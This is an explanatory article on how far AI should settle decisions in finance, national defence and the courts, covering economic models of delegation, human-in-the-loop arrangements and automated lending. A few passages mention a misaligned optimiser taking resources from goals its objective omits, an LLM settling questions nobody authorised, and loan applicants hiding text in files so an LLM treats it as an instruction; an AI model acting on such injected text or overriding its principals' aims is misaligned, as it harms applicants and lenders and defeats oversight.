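# Should AI systems make decisions in finance, national defence and the courts?

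## From factory forecasts to decisions about people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. For most of AI's commercial history, companies have used it to make estimates, and people have decided how to act on them. It now has a larger role in finance, national defence and the courts. Lenders let software refuse loans, armed forces use it to find and rank targets, and judges in many American courts see a computed risk score before deciding who waits for trial in jail. Delegation means giving a machine the power to settle all or part of a decision. Economists, lawyers, soldiers and philosophers disagree about how far it should go.

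Delegating work to AI in factories has caused little argument. In predictive maintenance, sensors on a pump record vibration and heat, and a model trained on earlier breakdowns estimates how likely the pump is to fail in the coming weeks, so that engineers can replace it during a planned stop. In quality inspection, a camera photographs each part on the line and a model picks out the scratched and misshapen ones. In demand forecasting, a model estimates how many units of each product a shop will sell next week, and the shop uses the estimate to order stock.

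All of these systems make frequent mistakes. An engineer opens a healthy pump because of a false positive (a harmless case wrongly flagged), or a camera misses a cracked part, which is a false negative (a harmful case missed). Firms accept both because the mistakes are usually cheap, come to light within days and can be put right. Staff can measure the rejected parts, and a shop knows by the weekend what it sold. The firm that chose the model also pays for most of its errors, so it has a strong reason to fix them.

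Farming shows how far this tolerance goes. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a 2019 survey by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a field robot called See & Spray that detects weeds among lettuce and cotton plants and sprays them on the spot. Its maker says this precision can cut the volume of herbicide by 80%. No farmer approves each spray, and it would be odd to require approval when a mistake usually kills a single plant.

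Some industrial decisions are harder. A missed crack in a turbine blade is expensive and irreversible, and some choices involve conflicting aims. At One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company, an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) analyses network data and recommends how to manage power use. People make the decision because it trades reliability and customers' experience against cost. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the case and treats a decision as a set of activities, from framing the situation to learning from the result. This is more useful than treating a decision as a single choice, because a firm can hand some of the activities to AI and keep the rest.

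### The parts of a decision

A burglar alarm illustrates the activities. In *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* (2018), the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a security company that must decide how to respond when an alarm goes off in a customer's home. It can send a guard, phone the owner or do nothing. They report that over 97% of such alarms are false.

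The decision starts with data, and the company needs three kinds. Training data are records of past alarms that note whether there was an intruder. Input data are what the sensors pick up tonight. Feedback data are what the guard finds on arrival, which the company can use to improve the model later.

A prediction uses data to estimate an unknown fact, such as whether a stranger set off an alarm. An ordinary motion sensor already makes a crude prediction by treating any movement as an intruder. If a camera that recognises the family and the dog is added, the rule becomes movement plus an unfamiliar face, and there are fewer false alarms.

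Even a very good prediction does not determine what to do. That also requires judgement, which means deciding how much each possible outcome or error matters. Of 1,000 alarms, fewer than 30 are real. Suppose a model lets the company ignore 900 of them but causes it to miss two burglaries. Alarm records alone cannot settle whether this is worthwhile, however many there are, because the answer depends on what a guard's trip costs and on what a burglary does to the people in the house. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) describe judgement as working out the payoff in each possible situation, and stress that this itself takes effort.

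Judgement is also needed before the model makes a prediction, because it determines which data the model gets. Cameras in every room would give a home security firm the best predictions, but many customers value their privacy and would rather have more false alarms than be filmed at home. Lenders and courts make the same kind of judgement, with more at stake, when they decide which facts about a person may count.

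The remaining parts are action, which here is the guard's trip, and responsibility, meaning who must answer for the result. The economists' scheme includes the outcome but not responsibility. A security company can manage without that part, since contracts and insurance cover most of what might go wrong. But when the decision is a prison sentence or an air strike, people expect a particular person to give reasons and face the consequences of a bad choice. American military rules reflect that expectation. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon with autonomous functions to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of that directive, also keeps commanders accountable for protecting Americans'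 civil liberties when their agencies use AI.

### Four levels of delegation

Now let the alarm go off at two in the morning, with a dispatcher on duty at the security company.

At the lowest level, the machine gives advice, which is called decision support. The dispatcher's screen shows the camera image and an 80% chance that it contains a stranger. The dispatcher considers this figure with any other information, such as a note that the owner's son often comes home late, and chooses a response.

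With a human in the loop, the machine proposes a specific action and a person must approve it before anything happens. For example, an order to send a guard appears, already filled in, and the dispatcher clicks to confirm. The dispatcher still has the final say, as with advice, but the task has shifted from working out what to do to looking for a reason to object, and a tired person with a long queue may stop looking. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

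With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person monitoring it steps in. The guard leaves after thirty seconds unless the dispatcher cancels. How well this works depends on the dispatcher's attention and the length of the delay. An override, a person's decision to depart from the machine's recommendation, takes almost no effort when the machine only gives advice, but here the dispatcher has to notice the problem in time.

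Under full delegation, the system sends guards by itself and the company reviews the monthly figures. This still relies on human judgement, because someone chose the probability above which the system sends a guard. But they chose it in advance for every house, without knowing, for example, that one family's son comes home late.

Better predictions also change which actions are worth considering. Agrawal and colleagues point out that if false alarms vanished altogether, sending a guard might no longer be the best response. They imagine a cartoonish device in the house that captures the intruder on the spot, faster than any guard could. But if a rare false alarm still occurred, the device could trap the owner's son, whereas a guard would only have an awkward conversation with him at the door.

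Everyday usage blurs these levels. *AI decision-making*, a primer from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, defines the term as covering systems that provide guidance or input to help people choose. That fits the first level and perhaps the second, though the primer allows for AI's role to grow. Military terms are more precise but do not match the levels exactly either. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" comes closest to its operator-supervised weapons. The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because, once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action, even though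 an operator can stop them.

The hardware also doesn't determine the level of automation. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, able to intervene while the drone runs the whole mission. Yet Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on whether to attack. That requirement is a choice that could be changed. Official policy allows different levels of human control. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper in which "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level.

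### What changes when the decision is about a person

Decisions about loans, military strikes and sentences differ from decisions about pumps and lettuces in three ways. The stakes are high. The aims are open to dispute, as when a bail judge has to weigh a defendant's freedom against the safety of strangers with no agreed way to compare the two. And the person who lives with the result did not choose the system and cannot easily leave it. A defendant cannot switch courts the way a manufacturer can replace inspection software it dislikes. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, has asked its readers to imagine being a defendant while a tool helps determine whether they await trial at home and then what sentence they receive. Many people who are comfortable with automated stock control would hesitate to accept this.

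The three fields differ in how soon, and how fully, they learn whether a decision was right. A trading firm learns within seconds or days whether a trade made money. A lender waits months or years, and then learns only about the people it accepted, since the applicants it turned away never get the chance to repay. Courts have the same problem, because a defendant in jail cannot show that he would have come back for trial. After an air strike, evidence about who died may arrive late, come from the same kind of sensors that picked the target, or never come at all. Armed forces do not always plan to collect it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone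 would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Ten officials are a small sample of a programme with more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, but continuous monitoring is how the military would check for mistakes, as a factory does by going through its reject bin.

Errors become harder to reverse in a similar order, from finance to the courts to defence. Money can make up for many financial errors, though not for everything that follows from a refused mortgage. An appeal court can quash a sentence and free the prisoner but cannot give back the months already served, and a military strike on the wrong building cannot be undone.

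Unlike systems that predict when a bearing will fail, systems used in finance, defence and the courts face opponents. Fraudsters study a lender's rules, and traders make money from any algorithm whose next move they can guess. In war, deception is systematic. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons and requires tests against adversaries who adapt. A system that performs very well on last year's images may therefore do badly against an enemy who has seen it work. In court, the opponents are lawful. Each side has the right to challenge the other's evidence, but that right is of little use if nobody can explain where a score came from.

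Of these decisions, a single small trade is most like a factory forecast, and a strike on a person is least like one. This ranking applies only to individual decisions. If many firms use similar models that make the same mistake at the same time, the combined damage can be greater than any single trade could cause.

### Decades of automated decisions

Much of the handover happened before today's officials started work, though public argument often treats it as still to come. In finance, the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to sell statistical scorecards to lenders, and it introduced its general-purpose credit score, the FICO score, in 1989. The OECD explains that in these older models, analysts hypothesised which attributes mattered and sorted customers into segments, while newer models derive the weights from large datasets.

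*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees that specialists built by hand. Since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, because a crew has only seconds to respond to a missile flying just above the waves. From the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security.

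Criminal justice has the longest record of the three. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared the files of 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons, found 21 factors that were associated with success or failure, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. Illinois was using scores of this kind in parole decisions in the 1930s, before there were computers to calculate them.

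These systems were all narrow. Each answered one question from a fixed list of inputs, so a parole score was no help with a contract dispute. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read, reason about and write documents, is not limited to a fixed list of inputs. The same model can go through a loan file, an intelligence report or a witness statement, propose a course of action and draft the reasons for it. This blurs the 2018 split, in which machines predicted and people judged. An LLM will also readily produce a weighing of the outcomes, so leaving judgement to people is now a choice, whereas it used to be close to a technical necessity.

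The strongest AI models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Methods for monitoring them and keeping them to their users' aims are still imperfect.

Older systems are still in use. Palantir, an American software company, says its MetaConstellation platform combines models that detect objects in satellite and radar data, alerts that follow rules set by the user, and an interface that takes questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues argue from such cases that an objection to one kind of military AI often does not hold for another, and that critics should name the system they mean. The same advice applies to banks and courts, where "AI" may mean a scorecard or a chatbot. The table shows the usual division of labour in late 2026, which varies between countries and institutions.

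| Field | Decision | What the machine does | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Small consumer loan | Scores the applicant and applies the lender's cut-off | Often the machine; staff take doubtful cases |
| Finance | Timing and size of a trade | Places orders by itself | The machine, within limits that people set |
| Defence | Attack on a target | Finds, ranks and proposes targets | An officer or operator, as far as US practice is public |
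| Defence | Missile approaching a ship | Detects, tracks and can fire | The machine, with an operator able to stop it |
| Courts | Bail, sentencing, parole | Scores the risk of reoffending or missing trial | A judge or parole board |
| Courts | Civil dispute | Searches, summarises and drafts | A judge or arbitrator |

The defence entries are the most likely to change soon. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin work by October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. The more of these weapons a force launches at once, the harder it becomes to have a person approve each attack.

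## The economics of handing over a decision

When spreadsheet software arrived in the late 1970s, it took over the recalculating that had taken up much of bookkeepers' time, and it made accountants and analysts far more productive. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to reorganise decision-making in a similar way. They treat recent AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, and ask how this affects the value of the human work that accompanies prediction, especially judgement.

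### Cheap prediction and costly judgement

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, people must use judgement to work out what each outcome is worth to them, which takes time and may not succeed. In textbook decision theory, they already know this. In one of the paper's examples, a scan report gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Even if those figures are accurate, somebody must still weigh the harm of an unnecessary operation against that of an untreated cancer, and the radiologist who reads the scan may not be the best person to do it.

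In the model, a decision maker chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that might turn out better or worse, and takes the safe one by default. Even a perfect forecast has no value to someone who cannot work out the payoffs, because they would know which situation is coming but still not know whether the risky option would be better in it. For someone who can work them out, the forecast saves effort, because they only need to think through one situation. Prediction and judgement therefore make each other more valuable, except when judgement is so hard that nobody attempts it or so easy that the person would have thought through every situation anyway.

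Better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgement more than others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the ability to spot hidden opportunities from the ability to spot hidden costs. If a lender refuses strangers by default, only good news can change its decision, so it benefits most from a colleague who notices unexpected merit in an applicant. Once the lender has a reliable score, it approves many strangers and benefits most from a colleague who notices trouble that the score missed. Average results improve but may also vary more, because the lender now takes risks that it used to avoid.

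On this account, automation happens when somebody has exercised the judgement beforehand and written it into the machine. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that common cases are easy to automate because people have met them often enough to know the best response. Very rare and unpredictable cases may be easy too, since nobody knows a better response than a cautious default, which a machine can apply as well as a person can. For example, a bank's software could approve the weekly supermarket payment and block a transaction unlike anything on file. Staff would deal with the cases in between, such as a customer who has started buying jewellery abroad.

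The economists acknowledge some gaps in their model. It has a single decision maker, so nobody in it reacts to anyone else's choices, and it does not explain how the machine acquires judgement. It also reserves judgement for humans because, they argued, AI had no way of working out what people value beyond rudimentary experiments. That assumption predates today's LLMs, though the 2018 paper anticipated part of the change. Each time a person corrects a machine, the correction becomes data, and with enough corrections the machine can predict what the person would have done. The economists saw obstacles in rare events, privacy and workers who have good reason to sabotage the training of their replacement.

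### The threshold rule

If somebody can put a cost on each kind of error, the decision reduces to a short formula. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, c_FN the cost of a false negative and c_FP the cost of a false positive, which here means a wrongful refusal. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the case has an expected cost of p × c_FN, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Refusing is cheaper when

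p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP, which rearranges to p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If approving someone who causes harm is as bad as refusing someone harmless, the right policy is to refuse anyone with more than a 50% chance of causing harm. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and most of the people refused near that threshold are harmless. The decision therefore requires a judgement about how bad each error is, as well as a prediction of the person's chance of causing harm.

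The rule does not account for who bears those costs. It puts a lender's loss from a default and a family's loss of a house after a wrongful refusal in the same fraction, weighted as the lender chose. It also treats cases one at a time, so it leaves out limits such as the number of jail beds.

In an invented example of the rule applied to delegation, 100 of 1,000 cases are bad. Missing a bad case costs 10 and refusing a good one costs 1, so accepting every case would cost 1,000 and refusing every case would cost 900. Human reviewers catch 60% of the bad cases and refuse 15% of the good ones, and their time costs 200. A machine catches 70% of the bad cases and refuses 12% of the good ones, and costs almost nothing to run.

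| Arrangement | Missed bad cases | Wrongly refused good cases | Other expected costs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 40, costing 400 | 135, costing 135 | 200 for review time | 735 |
| Machine, ordinary running | 30, costing 300 | 108, costing 108 | None | 408 |
| Machine with a 1% chance of a failure costing 40,000 | 30, costing 300 | 108, costing 108 | 400 | 808 |

In normal operation, the machine's errors cost 408 and the reviewers' cost 535, before counting the cost of review. The machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is the better choice whichever kind is worse. That would not be true of a machine that refused 20% of the good cases, which would turn away 45 more harmless people than the reviewers do and miss ten fewer bad cases. Leaving review time aside, that machine would be the better choice only if a missed case cost more than 4.5 times as much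 as a wrongful refusal, and accuracy data cannot settle whether it does.

The last row of the table adds the risk of a large-scale failure, which makes the machine worse than the reviewers. Suppose that each run of 1,000 cases carries a 1% chance of such a failure, perhaps because of a corrupted data feed or an attacker who has found a blind spot, and that it causes a loss of 40,000. The machine's expected loss rises by 400 to 808, compared with 735 for the reviewers. The two break even when the chance of failure is about 0.8%, which is the machine's ordinary advantage (327) divided by the loss from a failure (40,000). Human reviewers are less exposed to this risk because they tend to make different mistakes from one another. A single model repeats its mistake in every case it handles, and firms that rely on similar models can all make the same mistake at once.

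The answer now depends on the machine's chance of failure, which is very hard to measure. A machine with a 0.8% chance of failing in each run would have about a 5% chance of completing 365 runs without a failure. If a run is a day's work, the institution needs a year without failures before it can be reasonably confident that the true chance is below the break-even point, and even then only if conditions stay the same. A 1% chance of losing 40,000 also has the same expected loss as a certain bill for 400, but a bank that would be ruined by losing 40,000 has good reason to prefer the bill.

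A middle option is to let the machine decide while a small team watches for signs of trouble. If the team cut the chance of a failure to 0.3%, at a cost of 50 per run, the expected loss would be 408 + 120 + 50 = 578, less than with either the reviewers or the unattended machine. The benefit comes from watching the system as a whole, and the team would rarely need to look at individual cases.

The machine's 70% and 12% are also averages, and averages can mislead. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system to a bridge on pylons, where the pylons are tasks it has mastered and the planks between them sag. If spans of two metres alternate with spans of eight, the average span is five metres. But a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A cautious user who tolerates six metres would be right to stay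 off the bridge, even though its average span is within that limit. Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans's remedy is to let users see where the pylons are, so that they hand over the cases the machine handles well and keep the rest. The model doesn't include opponents. A fraudster or an enemy would seek out the long spans, which would raise exposure to them above 80%.

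### Formal and real authority

All of these calculations assume that whoever has the right to decide actually makes the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

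In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior can always overrule the subordinate. But a superior who has learned nothing does best to approve whatever the subordinate suggests, because a blind choice could be much worse. Real authority therefore goes to whoever has the information, and it shifts to subordinates when the superior has too many of them or too little time. They also show that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely the superior is to approve it after a cursory look. Their example is the outside member of a thesis jury, who first gets involved when the finished thesis arrives and usually has to accept it.

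When the subordinate is a machine, "human in the loop" describes only the person's formal authority. An officer who must approve 300 alerts in a shift has the right to refuse any of them but time to examine perhaps twenty, so the machine has real authority over the others. Agrawal and colleagues reach the same result in their 2018 paper without assuming that anyone is careless. In their model, a person judges less well the more kinds of case they monitor, so the best policy is to concentrate on the kinds where judgement matters most and leave the rest to the machine, including some where the person would have made a better decision. If the important kinds become more common, the person leaves even more of the others to the machine. This contradicts the common expectation that people will take on more of the work as it gets more complicated.

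Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement that closely resembles a human on the loop. The subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the superior can stop the project later at a cost. The superior then intervenes only when the damage from carrying on exceeds the cost of stopping. This works well for a marketing campaign, but not for an action that takes only seconds, because it is over before the superior learns anything about it.

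One of the main economic reasons for delegating a decision does not apply to machines. A person with real power over a decision works harder to get it right, because nobody can overrule the result. Software has no such motive, so this argument favours leaving the decision with a person. The case for approving a subordinate's proposals without checking them also assumes that subordinates admit when they have found nothing and that their proposals are, on average, good for the superior. An AI system that gives a confident answer in situations unlike its training data meets neither condition.

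### Why a better machine can make people try less

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to ask when an organisation should let an AI overrule an employee. The AI identifies the best option for the organisation with probability E and without effort. The employee finds out what the options are worth with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. Employees also have preferences of their own, like a lorry driver who would like to pass through a friend's town for lunch. When the employee's favourite option goes ahead, the organisation gets only a fraction α of the best possible payoff, B. If the AI has authority, the organisation expects

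E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If the AI has authority, the organisation follows the AI's choice when it finds one and the employee's choice otherwise. If the employee has authority, the order is reversed, and the organisation expects e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B.

If e were fixed, the organisation would always do at least as well with the AI in charge, because the AI's choice is worth more to the organisation. But e depends on who is in charge. When the AI is in charge, the employee's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives the employee less reason to work. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

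Under the paper's simplest formula for the cost of effort, an employee under AI authority has a success rate of 1 − E, where E is the AI's success rate. If α is 0.8, an organisation without an AI gets 0.8B, because the employee always succeeds. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the employee's success rate also falls to a half, and the organisation gets 0.5B + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8B, or 0.7B. It is therefore worse off even before counting the cost of the AI. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time for the organisation to get 0.8B again, and at 90% the organisation gets about 0.91B.

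This example makes the generous assumption that the unaided employee never fails. If that employee would have succeeded only 60% of the time, the same formula gives the organisation 0.48B with no AI, 0.62B with an AI that succeeds half the time and 0.78B with one that succeeds 75% of the time, so every improvement in the AI helps. The argument for holding back a better machine is therefore strongest where people are already very good and their effort responds sharply to how much it matters, and weak where they were doing badly without AI.

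Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from this trade-off. A near-perfect "replacement" AI should take over the decision. An "augmentation" AI gives better information to a person who stays in charge and keeps working. An "unreliable" AI has authority, but its owner deliberately leaves it worse than it could be so that employees stay alert. An "antagonistic" AI makes suggestions the employee dislikes enough to work to find a better option. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, illustrates this with hiring. If managers tend to hire people who resemble them, an unbiased AI may provoke them into reading every application so that they can argue for their favourites. This makes them more diligent but not fairer. If the AI can overrule them, their bias has less effect, but they lose interest. Athey told Miller that it may be worth leaving people in charge of decisions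 an AI could make better "because that motivates them to pay attention".

How much real reviewers slacken has to be measured, because a model can't establish it. The model also measures success only by the organisation's payoff. The job applicant's interests count only as far as the organisation cares about them, and the same would be true of a defendant or a civilian near a target. The model also leaves out whether anyone would accept a machine that its owner had made worse on purpose. A hospital or an air force that did this would struggle to justify the decision after the first avoidable death.

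An organisation and its reviewers may also disagree about which errors are worse. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies an organisation that can act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the case to a person who knows more but weighs errors differently. In terms of the threshold rule, suppose that the organisation refuses cases above 9%, while its reviewer, who minds missed cases less, refuses only those above 20%. The algorithm puts a case at 12%. If reading the file would move the reviewer's estimate to either 3% or 40%, both would make the same decision, so passing the case on is worthwhile. If it would move the estimate only to 5% or 18%, the reviewer will accept the case either way, and the organisation would do better to refuse it on the algorithm's prediction.

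Xu concludes that requiring a human in the loop can make some decisions worse than having no human at all, and that requiring the most accurate possible algorithm can too. Xu assumes that organisations know how their reviewers weigh errors, but few have ever asked them.

Overall accuracy can also be the wrong goal for an AI system when people choose which cases to hand over. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) point out that people make this choice by category, because they cannot see everything that distinguishes one case from another. Their example is a flight-booking agent that customers use for holidays but never for business trips. The designer should ignore errors on business trips, even if this lowers the agent's overall accuracy, because no customer will encounter those errors. A designer who does this should also make sure that customers don't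 start using the agent for business trips. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general.

### Aims that are hard to write down

Every calculation above depends on somebody having stated the costs correctly. Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Almost all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not specify what should happen in every situation. Agrawal and colleagues cite Jean Tirole's example of a supply contract that does not account for the price of oil. Both sides could have foreseen that the price might rise, but they did not think of it, because thinking through every possibility takes effort. Employment contracts specify even less. They mostly settle who gets to decide, rather than what to do in each situation, and Aghion and Tirole build their theory on this point.

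Human agreements work tolerably well despite their gaps because courts add the terms that any reasonable person would have expected, and custom and professional training fill much of the rest. A new loan officer told to reduce defaults does not need a clause that forbids turning away every applicant under thirty. A machine that optimises a written objective lacks this unwritten guidance unless its designers find a way to supply it.

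The earlier example shows how a machine can improve by its written measure while the people who depend on it end up worse off. The machine was meant to minimise ten times the number of missed cases plus the number of wrongful refusals, and its recorded loss was 408. Suppose that for 30 of the 108 people it wrongly refused, the refusal was a disaster that should have counted as 10, because they had nowhere else to go. The true loss is then 678. Engineers then train a new version that misses only 25 bad cases and wrongly refuses 120 good ones. Its recorded loss falls to 370, but if 60 of the 120 people have nowhere else to go, the true loss rises to 910.

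Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the harm from giving an agent only some of its principal's goals when resources are limited. If money, time and attention were unlimited, an agent could pursue the listed goals and leave everything else alone. When they are scarce, it can advance those goals by taking resources from whatever the objective omits, and a stronger optimiser takes more. Tests that use the same incomplete objective won't reveal the problem.

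LLMs change this somewhat. They are trained on the law, etiquette and professional codes that fill the gaps in agreements between people, and they can often infer what an instruction was meant to exclude. An LLM asked to reduce loan defaults would probably advise against banning applicants under thirty. The problem remains where people disagree about the missing term, such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime. An LLM can fill that gap with a reasonable guess, but it then settles a question that nobody authorised it to settle.

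### Deciding how much to hand over

Nobody can state the costs completely or measure rare failures well, so some writers look for rules that depend less on this information. In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, Sisodia (2026) proposes a "decision delegation matrix" that sorts decisions by how serious and reversible they are, and by how well somebody can independently check the machine's output. Sisodia offers it as a synthesis of research on finance, with no regulatory standing.

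| | Weak independent checks | Strong independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or hard to reverse | Human-owned: AI retrieves material and works through scenarios, and people decide | Co-decision: AI may recommend or prepare an action, but a person signs off and keeps an audit trail |
| Minor or easy to reverse | Assist or experiment: a person checks the output before anyone uses it | Bounded execution: the machine carries out selected actions within limits, with monitoring and a way to undo them |

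The matrix is a sensible guide for an office. It explains, for instance, why banks can automate meeting notes long before credit approval. An office can use reversibility in place of a precise estimate of the chance of error, because a mistake that staff can easily undo matters less, however often it happens. Strong checks limit the damage from a badly written aim, provided the checker knows the intended aim.

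The matrix has weaknesses too. It puts seriousness and reversibility on one axis, although a large payment sent to the wrong account may be easy to recover and a small disclosure of private information may be impossible to take back. Sisodia's limits also need to apply to the whole run of decisions. In the worked example, no single case can cost more than 10, but the system-wide failure costs 40,000. A cap on how many cases the machine may settle before somebody checks the totals would help more than a cap on the size of each case. The matrix also leaves out time. It would have a person decide whether to fire at a missile approaching a ship, a decision that warships automate because a person would make it too late.

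Other proposals give an AI more authority as its record improves. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, represents authority as a weight, α, between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α in the model of employee effort). The organisation acts on α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times the recommendation of a method it already trusts. If the AI suggests holding 60% of a fund in shares, the trusted method suggests 40% and α is 0.25, the fund holds 45%. The weight rises as evidence builds up that the AI is reliable, and falls when that evidence weakens or the risks grow. Dixon keeps the AI's stated confidence separate from trust, so that a system cannot gain authority merely by reporting high confidence.

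Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly returned to the trusted method did better. The adaptive policy had an advantage because it was built to maximise the objective used for scoring, and most of the others were not. In a further test on historical market data, its investment performance was only competitive.

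A weighted average also works only for decisions that come in degrees. A fund can hold 45% of its money in shares, but a judge must either release a defendant or not. The nearest equivalent is to give the machine a small share of the cases and increase it as results come in. A lender can do that with small loans, though it won't learn whether the applicants the machine refuses would have repaid. Rare failures are a harder problem. A few dozen runs without a failure provide almost no evidence about a 0.8% risk, and suppliers often replace a model long before a year of runs is complete. Each replacement makes the old record a weaker guide to the new system, so an organisation that takes the rule seriously would cut the machine's authority at every major upgrade, even as the supplier promises better performance.

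## Lending decisions

Consumer lending suits gradual delegation to AI better than most fields. A large lender makes thousands of similar decisions a week, each loan is small beside the whole portfolio, and within a few years most borrowers have either repaid or stopped paying. Lenders have therefore delegated more of their decisions than courts or armies have. For many small loans, software approves or rejects the application in seconds and the applicant never speaks to anyone.

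### How an application becomes a decision

Suppose a nurse applies online for $15,000 to buy a used car. She enters her income, job, rent and the details of the car. The lender's system adds her credit report, a credit bureau's record of her past loans, cards and missed payments. It also checks for signs of fraud, such as twenty applications from the same phone.

A model then turns the data into a credit score, which represents the probability that she will default, or stop repaying. A traditional scorecard adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact. A machine-learning model can also take combinations of facts into account. For example, it might count a large debt against someone paid by the job but not against someone on a steady salary, while the scorecard would deduct the same points from both.

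The lender compares the score with a cut-off. Under the threshold rule, a lender that loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above about 9%. Many lenders set two cut-offs and send applicants who score between them to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications. Lenders also apply fixed policies, such as a limit on how much to lend against a car of a given value.

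The score usually also affects the loan terms for applicants who pass. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) found that a large American car lender's profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan when it adopted automated scoring. Screening out risky borrowers and offering more generous loans to safe ones contributed about equally to the increase.

If the lender refuses the nurse, American law requires it to notify her and make the main reasons available. She can correct a mistake in her credit report, send more documents or ask the lender to reconsider, but federal law gives her no right to have a person review her case. European law gives applicants that right in some circumstances.

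### People, language models and the paperwork

Underwriters still handle borderline applications that fall between the cut-offs, fraud alerts, income that is hard to verify, and many large loans. How much else they do varies by lender. Khoei notes in *When Models Fail* that some car lenders automate a large share of their decisions while others still depend mainly on people. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of the AI uses reported by firms across British finance involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Sisodia, who cites the survey, adds that foundation models, the broad class that includes LLMs, accounted for 17% of uses. These figures predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and they cover everything from fraud detection to customer service.

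LLMs have mainly changed the work around credit scoring. An LLM can extract figures from documents that a scorecard cannot process, such as a bakery's accounts, its lease and a letter from the owner explaining a bad year. It can then draft the memo on which an underwriter bases the decision. An AI agent can also ask the owner for a missing bank statement, check it against the declared income and assemble the file. The approval stays with a person, as Sisodia's matrix recommends for serious decisions.

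An underwriter who reads only an LLM's summary depends on what the LLM included, so some of the authority over the decision has moved to the software even though a person signs. Using LLMs to read documents also creates new opportunities for fraud. Anyone can now generate a convincing pay slip, and a dishonest applicant can hide text in a file in the hope that the LLM will treat it as an instruction. Letters and bank statements also show the LLM names, addresses and places of worship, which lenders took care to keep out of their scorecards.

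### An experiment with two million applications

The strongest field experiment on automated underwriting tested an older and narrower system. In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States began running an automated underwriter alongside its human ones. The firm competes with other lenders to buy loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. It assigned each application at random, with equal probability, to the machine or a person. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) followed about two million applications and the 140,000 resulting loans.

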